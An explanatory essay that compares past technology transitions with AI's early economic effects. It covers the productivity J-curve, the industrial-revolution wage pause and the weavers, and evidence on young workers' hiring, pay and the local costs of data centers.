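"The Productivity J-Curve" uses stock market values to estimate assets that the accounts don't record. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets would cost to replace, the difference may be the value of unrecorded assets. The paper compares the market values of listed American companies with their balance sheets from 1962 to 2017. Each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about a dollar of market value, as expected. Each dollar of accumulated research and development was associated with between about $1.50 and $2.80, depending on the other variables controlled for.

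They had no similar company data for computers. Instead they assumed that each dollar of hardware or software went with $10 of market value, a little below an earlier estimate of about $12 by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang. They also adjusted the equation, because statisticians do not observe capital's share of output directly. They assign to recorded capital whatever labor does not receive, which includes the return to hidden capital. On the further assumption that hidden and recorded capital grow at the same rate, the equation becomes, with η for hidden investment's share of true output:

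g_A∗ = (1 − η) g_A + η (g_I − g_K)

The effect on measured productivity depends on whether hidden investment grows faster than capital in general. Companies had spent steadily on research and development for decades, so the two errors nearly cancelled, and the adjusted TFP level was 1.6 percent below the official one at the end of 2017. Adjusting for hardware raised the level by 3.2 percent by the end of 2016. Software investment had grown much faster than other investment almost every year, and adjusting for it raised the level by 12.4 percent by the beginning of 2017. With all the adjustments combined, US TFP was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The period in which official figures understate productivity can therefore last well over a decade, as Syverson points out in a 2026 essay. For software, that period was still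 under way when the data ended.

The 15.9 percent depends heavily on the assumption that each dollar of recorded software goes with $10 of market value, which implies that the company holds $9 of unrecorded assets. Some of that $9 could reflect something else, such as profits from a dominant market position or investors' optimism, neither of which is output that the statisticians missed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes markets price companies correctly. They also tried multipliers of 5, 3 and 2, which shrink the adjustment, though for software it remains noticeable and keeps growing.

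Timing is a more basic problem for using the J-curve to explain Solow's paradox. In the J-curve estimates, hidden investment became noticeable only in the 1990s. Software's effect was greatest at the end of that decade, in the middle of the boom, when official figures understated TFP growth by up to about 1.25 percentage points a year. Adjusted TFP grew 2.20 percent a year between 1995 and 2004, compared with 1.63 percent in the official figures, so mismeasurement hid part of the boom. But it can explain little of the weak growth that Solow saw in 1987. For the 1980s, the simpler explanation that firms had too few computers and had not yet reorganized around them fits the evidence better.

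Hidden investment does not explain why the boom ended either. Official TFP growth fell by 1.23 points, to 0.40 percent a year, between 1995–2004 and 2005–2017. Growth adjusted for hidden investment fell by 1.49 points, to 0.71 percent. Hidden investment was large in both periods, so counting it raises both growth rates and leaves the drop slightly bigger. The adjustment assumes that each dollar of software came with the same amount of hidden investment throughout. If that amount rose over time, part of the slowdown would disappear. If official TFP had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, American GDP at the end of 2017 would have been about $3.5 trillion, or roughly 17 percent, higher.

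One possible reason for the slowdown is that many gains from computers happened only once. When a retailer reorganizes around scanners and shared sales data, its productivity rises to a new level and then grows at its normal rate. Baily and Kane (2026) describe a similar pattern for innovations whose effect on growth fades as the market becomes saturated. They expect general-purpose technologies to raise growth for longer. Computing is a clear example of such a technology, yet the acceleration lasted only about ten years. Syverson's essay puts the usual length of such booms at one or two decades. Even so, ten years of growth at 3.0 percent instead of 1.5 percent leaves output per hour about 16 percent higher, and it remains higher after growth slows.

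### Peng's estimate of the delay

In a note to clients dated July 1, 2026, Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng tried to measure how long computers took to raise productivity. She used data on many industries over many years to see what happened to productivity after an industry raised its investment in information and communications technology (ICT). Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*) and the financial news site Wallstreetcn (Zhao Ying, 2026, in Chinese) reported the results.

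Each one-percentage-point rise in ICT investment as a share of the capital stock was followed by slightly lower measured productivity growth for the first four years. Gains became statistically significant only around the eighth year and peaked near the twelfth, at about 0.6 percentage points.

These lags start from an industry's own investment, while the fifteen-year lag starts from the launch of the personal computer. The two are consistent. ICT investment was already climbing in the early 1980s, with professional services, wholesale trade, transportation and finance among the early spenders. An industry that invested in 1985 would have seen clear productivity gains by 1993 and the largest ones around 1997.

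Peng also estimated that every dollar of ICT hardware needed at least $1.70 of intangible investment. Zhao reports that about two-thirds of this (roughly $1.13) went on software and databases and the rest (57 cents) on reorganizing work. The total is far less than the $9 of hidden assets per dollar in the J-curve estimates. Peng's figure is a minimum, and it adds up kinds of spending, while the J-curve estimates infer value from share prices. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the 15.9 percent adjustment is better read as near the top of the plausible range than as a central estimate. American statisticians now count most business software as investment, so the part of Peng's $1.70 that is missing from the accounts may be closer to 57 cents.

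Spending on reorganization did not pick up until the mid-1990s, about ten years after companies began putting personal computers on desks. According to Lichtenberg, the industries that eventually gained most were those that spent most on redesigning work, not those that bought hardware earliest or spent most on it. This is the best evidence in the computing case that reorganization determined how quickly productivity rose.

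High prices also delayed the gains. Chips and telecommunications equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s, and prices fell clearly only in the 1990s, when more chipmakers entered the market and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened up competition in communications equipment. The internet and mobile phones were also worth little to each user until many other people had them, which happened in the United States in the second half of the 1990s. Cheaper equipment, wider networks and new ways of working all arrived within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell from industry panel data how much each contributed.

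An industry that invests heavily may also differ from others in ways that raise its productivity years later, such as tougher competition. The data also cover only one wave of technology. If Peng's timing were a general rule, the heavy spending of the late 1990s should have raised productivity most between about 2008 and 2012, but productivity growth was weak in those years. The financial crisis may have hidden the gains, or the twelve-year peak may apply only to the first round of computer investment. Later rounds, in firms that already knew how to use computers, may have raised productivity sooner or by less.

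## Why wages lagged output in the industrial revolution

Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. In early nineteenth-century Britain, output per worker was already rising, but workers' pay was not. The economic historian Robert Allen later named this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described how the workers lived in *The Condition of the Working Class in England in 1844*.

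Allen (2009) calculated in *Engels' pause* that output per worker in Britain rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, wages rose faster than output per worker, by 123 percent compared with 90 percent.

| Period | Output per worker | Part due to TFP | Part due to capital per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.39% |
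| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 0.89 | 0.30 | 1.61% |

The two parts add up to slightly more than the total because a growing workforce had less land per head. Before 1800 there was little growth, and wages kept up. By 1830 the average worker produced about 21 percent more than in 1800, but the average wage bought no more. Wages rose after 1830 but still trailed output, mostly in the early years.

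The gains from growth that did not go to wages went to the owners of capital. Allen estimates that labor's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the mid-nineteenth, while the share going to profits rose from 20 percent to more than 40. The annual return on capital roughly doubled, from near 10 percent to more than 20.

### Why profits rose first

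Allen attributes the lag in wages to a shortage of capital. If better methods let 100 workers produce what 120 used to, those 100 workers need roughly the equipment of 120. Britain's workforce was also growing fast, and every new job in a growing town required housing and streets as well as tools. Demand for capital therefore rose much faster than supply, so its owners could charge more for it.

Employers could do little to reduce their use of capital. Allen estimates that when its cost rose 10 percent relative to wages, they used only about 2 percent less of it per worker. Many trades had only one practical way to do the work. In the 1760s wages were much higher in England than in India, yet weavers in both countries used much the same kind of loom.

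High profits eventually ended the shortage. Working-class households on average saved nothing, so investment came from landlords, who by Allen's estimate saved about 14 percent of their income, and from capitalists, who saved about 20 percent:

investment's share of income = (0.196 × profits' share) + (0.138 × rents' share)

The country invests 6.7 percent of its income if profits and rents are each 20 percent of that income, and 9.6 percent if profits are 42 percent and rents 10 percent. Actual investment rose from about 6 percent of income in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s and 1840s. Around the middle of the nineteenth century, capital began to grow as fast as the workforce and its productivity combined, and from then on wages rose with output.

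Allen also ran the model without some of the historical changes. With productivity growth held at its pre-industrial rate, the economy did not grow and inequality did not change. With no population growth, wages rose with little delay. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were keeping up with output, so population growth alone cannot produce a pause in wage growth. In Allen's account, it did so only while capital was scarce.

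Allen's model reproduces the timing of the pickup in wage growth, which he did not build into it. However, he chose the model's settings to match estimates of how income was divided in 1770 and 1860, so the explanation depends on those estimates being about right.

### The handloom weavers

National averages don't show how much the worst-affected workers lost. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) examines the cotton weavers, whose trade first gained from machinery and then collapsed.

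In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. By about 1795 it took 300. Cheap yarn made cloth cheaper, so people bought more of it and demand for weavers rose. Handloom weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so many former spinners took it up at home. In the 1780s and 1790s weavers reportedly earned as much as 40 shillings for a four-day week.

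Wages in the trade then fell by more than half in fourteen years. Acemoglu and Johnson use a wage series that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910.

| Year | Handloom weavers, weekly pay | Cotton factory workers, weekly pay | Number of handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240 | 121 | 184,000 |
| 1820 | 99 | 124 | 240,000 |

By 1830 a weaver earned 75 pence a week. A parliamentary committee of 1835 averaged the weights of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat that a weaver could buy with a week's income, and found that the average fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825. The committee was responding to weavers' petitions, so some witnesses may have exaggerated, but observers with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

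Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse in handloom weavers' pay to the power loom, which needed far less labor. The timing fits only partly, because about 85 percent of the fall in pay between 1806 and 1830 had happened by 1820, and the power loom spread widely only in the 1820s. Britain had 14,150 power looms in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. Even if each loom in 1820 did the work of four handlooms, together they would have replaced about 57,000 handlooms, when there were 240,000 handloom weavers. Factory cloth could still have pulled down the price of all cloth, but crowding must have mattered too, since the trade gained 56,000 people as pay collapsed.

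Few weavers left the trade, because they had few alternatives. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, no other industry nearby was booming, and machines already did most of the spinning. Some weavers also preferred independence to factory discipline. The trade did not shrink much until the 1830s, and 43,000 people remained in it in 1850. Kishtainy describes mid-century Manchester weavers working 18-hour days to survive.

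After inflation, factory workers' pay also fell, by about 10 percent between 1806 and 1820. Average real pay across the cotton industry roughly halved while cotton became one of the country's largest industries.

### New tasks and bargaining power

Acemoglu and Johnson argue, against the usual view in economics, that higher productivity raises wages only under certain conditions. They reason that a wage depends on how much one more worker would add to output, which can fall while average output per worker rises. Suppose ten handloom weavers make 100 yards of cloth a week, and a factory then makes 200 yards a week with two people minding power looms. Output per worker has risen from 10 yards to 100, but a third person with no loom to mind would add almost nothing, so the factory has no reason to hire one.

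Wages recover if the technology creates work elsewhere, either in a connected trade, as when cheap yarn created jobs for weavers, or through entirely new tasks. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, new tasks were not central to British industry until the railways of the 1830s and were not widespread until after about 1850.

Acemoglu and Johnson also give a political reason wages lagged. Before 1832, fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, so employers could keep most of any gain. They take this argument from the historian E. P. Thompson, who stressed that factory workers also lost control over their hours and pace of work.

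In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor, but two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* that withdrew this view. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress persuaded him, though they have no direct proof. Other historians believe he still expected workers to gain in the long run.

The weavers' history supports the argument about tasks better than the argument about power. Weavers had no vote or legal unions in the 1780s and 1790s either, yet their pay rose sharply because merchants needed more of them. Bargaining power may have affected how much workers gained once demand was strong, but the demand seems to have come first.

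Allen's account and Acemoglu and Johnson's predict nearly the same path for national wages, so those figures can't show which is right. They differ on what ends a pause in wage growth. In Allen's model, investment ends it without any change in law or in the kind of technology firms adopt. In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, wages may never catch up with output if firms keep automating and workers still have little bargaining power.

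### The case against the pause

Historians disagree about how much wages rose, partly because they disagree about prices. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) compares the main wage series and corrects the output figure that Allen used.

| Estimate | Rise, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Real wages, Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% |
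| Real wages, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |
| Output per worker, as Allen reported it | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer estimate | 38% |

Clark's figures show no lag, and he concluded that workers were the main winners of the industrial revolution. That conclusion also depends on a low estimate of output growth, which Allen rejects. Clark estimated rents from new leases on charity-owned property. Rents were rising quickly during the Napoleonic Wars, so new leases cost more than the average lease. This made Clark's estimate of national income in 1801 too high and later growth look too slow. Allen adds that even Clark's price index shows a pause in real wages, but a milder one. Crafts, though skeptical of the pause, sees no good reason to prefer Clark's wage data or those of Humphries and Weisdorf.

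The historian Max Hartwell made the optimistic case in the 1960s, arguing that wages could hardly have fallen while average income was rising, unless inequality or unemployment had grown by an implausible amount. According to Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*, the debate had faded before Lindert and Williamson's *English Workers' Living Standards during the Industrial Revolution* (1983) revived it with new estimates for 1755 to 1851.

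The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, drew on this tradition in a December 2025 article, *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*. ITIF quotes an *Economic History Review* article that found material gains after 1820 "even bigger" than optimists had claimed. The quoted article is almost certainly Lindert and Williamson's, which predates Feinstein's more pessimistic index by fifteen years. Gains after 1820 are also consistent with flat wages before then.

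ITIF's other points are stronger. It cites research finding that labor's share of income hardly changed between 1820 and 1870, and notes that Britain was paying off war debts and suffering repeated bad harvests. Labor productivity grew by less than 0.4 percent a year from 1770 to 1830, so there was little new income to divide.

Crafts makes the most damaging objection, which concerns the choice of prices. An employer compares a worker's wage with the price of what the worker makes, whereas the worker compares it with the price of food and rent. The two comparisons are linked:

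real wage ÷ output per worker = labor's share of income × (price of output ÷ price of what workers buy)

Real wages fall behind output per worker when employers keep more of the income or when the things workers buy become more expensive relative to the things they make. Allen's explanation depends on employers keeping more of the income, but Crafts's figures point to the change in relative prices. Between 1800 and 1840, real wages fell about 8 percent relative to output per worker, even though labor's share of income rose from 55.8 to 59.2 percent, because the price of output fell 13 percent relative to the cost of living.

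Cotton cloth became cheaper much faster than bread. Britain exported a great deal of it, so foreign customers received part of the gain, and a given quantity of British exports bought 44 percent fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801. Profits rose from 17 percent of income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but at the expense of landlords' rents, which Crafts calls a redistribution between old and new money.

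If Crafts is right, the fall in labor's share of income that Allen's model explains did not occur. Part of the mechanism could still be correct, since profits did grow and could have financed investment without reducing workers' share.

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (May 2026) used Crafts's work to argue that politicians, not machines, were to blame for the pause in wage growth, through war and high tariffs on imported grain. It also noted that the number of Britons in work grew from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and that unemployment was generally modest.

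Allen had already considered food prices and decided they were incidental because the model reproduced the wage data without them, but that is a weak defense if the model was fitted to the wrong shares of income. Crafts's own table gives a better reason to doubt that tariffs were the whole story. Parliament repealed the grain tariffs in 1846, and real wages rose 17 percent between 1840 and 1850. But the cost of living barely changed relative to the price of output over that decade, so cheaper food does not explain why wages caught up. Instead, labor's share of income rose to 65 percent, though it was back to 60 percent by 1860.

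Allen and the critics largely agree on only one cause, faster population growth. The population grew about 0.36 percent a year between 1700 and 1770 and 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts estimates that before industrialization, growth on this scale would have cut real wages by about 25 percent. Wages instead rose slightly, so the new technology may have prevented a steep fall.

### What is left of the pause

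Real wages rose less than 5 percent from 1790 to 1830 in the series that both Allen and Crafts use. Clark's series shows more growth, but it is the outlier. Critics mostly dispute whether machines caused the stagnation, though the cause matters little to a family whose pay bought about the same amount of food for two generations.

Output per worker grew faster than wages, but by less than Allen first estimated. Between 1780 and 1840 it rose 30 percent relative to wages in his original figures and about 15 percent in Crafts's. Because the gap came mainly from prices, the claim that factory owners took most of the growth at workers' expense looks doubtful.

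The length of the wage lag is also uncertain. The 30 to 60 years that people quote for the industrial revolution is how long wages stagnated (1800 to 1830, or 1780 to 1840), not how long they took to catch up with output per worker. On Allen's growth rates, wages did not match the 1800–1830 rise in output per worker until about 1852, a lag of about 22 years. On Crafts's figures, the same calculation gives about four years, or eight if it starts from 1770. If Crafts's figures are right, most of the stagnation reflects slow productivity growth rather than a failure to share the gains with workers.

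Nobody seriously disputes the harm to the weavers. Crafts, who thinks the industrial revolution is a poor precedent for AI, calls the effect of mechanization on some workers "devastating", and gives another example, the farm laborers who rioted after threshing machines took their winter earnings. But the number of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, which suggests that new tasks began to spread earlier than Acemoglu and Johnson allow, though there is no sign that many handloom weavers got these jobs.

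Wages also leave out much of what made life better or worse. Cotton clothing became cheaper, which helped even households with no mill workers. But death rates rose in several fast-growing industrial towns from the 1820s, and in parts of Manchester 33 privies served 7,095 people.

### Steam arrived after the pause

Crafts's estimates suggest that steam power contributed little to productivity growth before 1830, so the pause is unlikely to show what a general-purpose technology does to wages. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. It added 0.20 points a year from 1830 to 1850, and 0.41 points from 1850 to 1870, nearly a century after the patent.

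In 1830 Britain had about 165,000 horsepower of steam, which The Economist compares to 1,000 modern cars. Income from steam engines was about 0.4 percent of national income. As with computers before the 1990s, this share was too small for even rapid growth in their use to raise productivity much. Doubling the stock of engines per worker in ten years would have added about 0.03 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

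Early steam engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so they were profitable mainly where coal was cheap. High-pressure engines, which also suited railways and ships, were not widely used until the second half of the nineteenth century. Engineers understood the science poorly, and the price of steam power fell far more slowly than the price of computing has. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 percent of workers, and most other trades had hardly changed.

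Steam did not raise productivity across the economy until between 1850 and 1870, when wages were rising too, so it cannot have caused much of the wage stagnation before 1830. The weavers lost their living to a few machines in one industry, while population growth and high food prices were putting pressure on wages generally.

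## What AI has cost so far and who has paid

The people who may have lost most to AI are harder to find and count than the handloom weavers were, because many of them are young and missed out on jobs that employers never advertised. The drop in hiring of young people for work that AI can do is well documented, although its size is uncertain. Researchers suspect that AI is one of the causes, but nobody has shown how much of the drop it explains. Data centers also clearly harm some of their neighbors. Some forecasts predict mass unemployment, but it has not happened.

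American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add about 90,000. The Labor Department also removed 78,000 jobs from its counts for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). Low unemployment is weaker evidence about AI's effect on jobs than it seems. Because the workforce is aging and immigration has slowed, employers can hire fewer people without leaving more of them out of work. The unemployment rate also doesn't reflect people working in jobs below their training, such as a graduate who trained as an accountant and now serves coffee.

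Few workers report that AI has taken their job. In the summer of 2026 Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3 percent, or roughly 40 people, said yes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 9 percent thought AI had helped them get a promotion or advance. But someone who applied for junior positions that employers had stopped filling would also answer no, because they never had those jobs to lose.

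### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could speed up.

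Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

Employment in exposed jobs fell by 11 percent, and the rest of that 19 percent shortfall reflects growth in other jobs that the exposed ones did not share. A young person who gives up on software and becomes an electrician widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the exposed group and raising it in the comparison group. Across all occupations, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent.

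Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10 percent in the most exposed occupations. Firms hired fewer people but did not dismiss young staff more often. Separations, which include both dismissals and resignations, became less common after 2022.

Two details make AI a plausible cause. First, Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its chatbot, Claude, to do tasks for them or to help them do the tasks themselves. Young people's employment fell where the first kind of use was common. The second kind had no clear effect on the young and went with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. Second, young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge people can learn from books and written procedures, the sort language models are trained on, while occupations that depend on experience added older workers.

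Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's effect, and their checks show how much the results depend on the method. The table compares young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with those in the least exposed fifth.

| Data and method | Period | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls, no adjustment | Nov 2022 to June 2026 | 18 points |
| ADP payrolls, adjusted for occupations' share of college graduates | Nov 2022 to June 2026 | 9 points |
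| ADP payrolls, annual averages | 2022 to 2024 | 13 points |
| American Community Survey, a Census Bureau survey | 2022 to 2024 | 2 points, not distinguishable from zero |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, perhaps because something other than AI hurt graduates' prospects, such as the schooling they missed during the pandemic. But AI may be hurting graduates precisely because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

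The last row is more troubling because the gap is 2 points in a national survey and 13 in payroll records. ADP's customers in the sample are larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. In a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace most of the difference to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The survey comparison also stops in 2024, before the gap reached its present size. Even with these explanations, nobody yet knows how large the national effect is.

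Other public data do show a gap. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) finds one in government records of employment by industry and state. Between 2022 and the end of 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in industries exposed to generative AI fell about 16 percent relative to other industries and to workers aged 35 to 44. In the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, the equivalent decline was about 12 percent by one method and 2 percent by another.

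They then ran the same calculation on the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and the years just after them. The relative losses were about 15 and 18 percent, long before language models were available. Young people seem to fare worse in these industries whenever hiring slows, probably because first-time job seekers depend entirely on firms hiring. In the earlier recessions exposed industries shed older workers as well, whereas this time the number of older workers seems to have risen a little. The gap is also larger than is usual outside a recession. AI may have contributed to those differences, but Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot attribute the decline to it from their data.

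### Interest rates and pandemic hiring

American firms, especially technology firms, hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and ChatGPT came out eight months later. A company that had hired too many people and then faced expensive borrowing would have stopped recruiting junior staff in 2023 even if it had never used AI. Comparing hiring in 2022 with hiring today therefore combines the effects of overhiring, higher interest rates and AI.

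The payroll data allow a rough test of each explanation. If interest rates explained the gap, it should shrink when comparing occupations that are equally sensitive to rates, but it only falls from 17.9 points to 17.8. This test is limited because the measure of sensitivity comes from episodes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make and build things. The gap also kept widening for years after rates peaked, which is stronger evidence against this explanation.

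Young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, and has since fallen 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 took young people's relative employment below its 2018–2019 level, which the end of the boom alone should not have done.

Overhiring probably explains little of the decline in young workers in AI-exposed occupations since 2022. It could push their number below its old level, because an employer that hired too many 23-year-olds in 2021 may skip several years of new graduates. But those hires are now 28, so if this had happened, exposed occupations should have gained workers aged 26 to 30 compared with other occupations, and they seem to have lost a few.

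Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. People can do many exposed jobs from home, and some firms may avoid hiring beginners whom they can't train in person. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that accounting for remote work removes much of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on payroll data, and the link remained.

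The most direct test compares firms that use AI with firms that don't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) did this in Denmark by matching survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to government records of pay and hours. It covered 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, journalists and customer support staff. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had made no difference to the average user's earnings or hours, and the data were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 percent.

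Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not reduce their young staff any more than other workplaces did. If AI were directly replacing beginners, the workplaces that encouraged chatbots should have made larger reductions.

I would not rely much on this as a guide to late 2026, because the records end in December 2024, when models could not carry out long tasks on their own.

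The comparison is also less clear because about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots even where employers did not promote them. A firm that has not adopted AI may also stop hiring because it expects to adopt it later. By contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), cited by Meng and Chen, found slower junior hiring at American firms that had adopted AI.

### Where the missing recruits went

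Young people who don't get the job they trained for usually take another. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measured how exposed each college major is to AI, using the occupations its recent graduates had entered. According to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper, initial employment among graduates of the most exposed majors fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. For someone who would have started on $50,000, that is $6,500 less a year.

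The loss does not show up as unemployment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) covers June through August 2026, when the new class was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result.

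These findings are compatible, because Orr and colleagues single out the most exposed majors while Fairlie and Wu mostly study graduates as a whole. A moderate loss for some majors can disappear in the average. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, doubts that AI exposure is what has weakened the job market for young graduates. In 2017, they were more likely than they are today to work in jobs that don't need a degree.

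### The 1.5 million missing office jobs

The largest estimate of jobs already lost, about 1.5 million, comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, and would have about 33.4 million if they had kept growing as they did between 2005 and 2019 (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* says of the missing workers, "They're not being hired in the first place."

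About 700,000 of the 1.5 million is an actual fall in employment since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 is growth that would have occurred if the earlier trend had continued, which is doubtful because the workforce is growing more slowly.

The starting date, April 2023, also counts against AI as the main cause, because ChatGPT was then only five months old and few companies could have reorganized their offices around it. The report acknowledges that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may account for some of the gap. It also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share barely changed in the wider economy. This looks more like an effect of AI, but the drop is small.

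RAISE US has more than $500 million to spend on retraining workers, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). A group with that purpose has some reason to expect displacement, though it acknowledges other explanations in its report. The 1.5 million figure is best read as an upper limit on the number of white-collar jobs lost to AI so far, and the true number may be a small fraction of it.

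### Pay

Average hourly earnings rose 3.0 percent in the year to November 2026, the slowest pace since May 2021, while inflation was near 4 percent. An hour's work therefore bought about 1 percent less than it had a year earlier. Nearly every employee bears this cost, but little evidence connects it to AI. Fuel prices were rising fast in 2026, which cuts real pay regardless of AI.

Comparisons between occupations disagree about the direction of AI's effect on pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, though their data exclude bonuses and shares. According to Fortune (2026), J. Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found that AI was raising experienced workers' wages in the same occupations where it was reducing entry-level hiring.

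In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They found no effect on employment, but real wage growth fell after 2023 by 6.7 percent in the occupations that used AI most, and by 24.3 percent among service workers. They estimated the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

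A loss of that size should be visible in payroll records, but it isn't. Low-paid workers also received unusually large raises just after the pandemic, so their slower pay growth from 2023 may be partly a return to normal. The claim that AI has lowered pay is only a suspicion so far, with weaker support than the claim that it has reduced hiring.

### The bill for data centers

Technology companies and their shareholders pay first for the data centers that AI runs on. Some of the largest companies now spend more cash than their businesses bring in (negative free cash flow), so they have to draw on savings or borrow. Like firms' spending on reorganization, this spending counts toward the timing claim only where the people who bear the cost will not share in the return.

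The spending is large enough to stand out in the national accounts. Business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent, or about 8 percent in three months.

Home building shrank at a rate of 3.3 percent in the same quarter, which Rainey attributes to competition from data centers. Both kinds of project need electricians, construction crews, electrical equipment and loans, and a technology company can usually outbid a house builder. People hoping to buy a new home then face higher prices or a longer wait. Data centers are probably contributing to the decline, but nobody has established by how much, because borrowing costs also discourage home building and one quarter's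 figures cannot separate the two effects.

### Living near a data center

The clearest costs are physical. A data center complex in Port Washington, Wisconsin, is about two miles long, judging by a drive time reported in the newsletter Gradient Flow. People nearby hear a continuous hum and occasional rattling. The noise is easy to trace to its source, and the people who hear it gain no more from AI than people who live far away.

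Electricity is the larger issue, and the effect on household bills depends on who pays for the grid. Suppose a utility with one million customers spends $600 million on power lines and substations for a new data center. If it spreads the cost over all its customers for 20 years, each pays $30 a year before interest. If the developer pays, customers owe nothing for that equipment, but their bills could still rise if the data center uses up cheap power and the utility has to buy or build more. Developers often promise that household rates won't go up. Residents whose utilities have repeatedly raised rates tend not to believe them, and the promise protects households only as far as a contract enforces it.

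Data centers' water use probably gets more attention than it deserves. Many newer data centers recycle their cooling water, and some use less than nearby golf courses. This isn't true of every site, so a town has good reason to ask for its own project's figures. The pollution mostly occurs elsewhere. A data center may emit little itself while its extra demand for electricity keeps gas-fired power plants running, so people in another county may breathe the exhaust.

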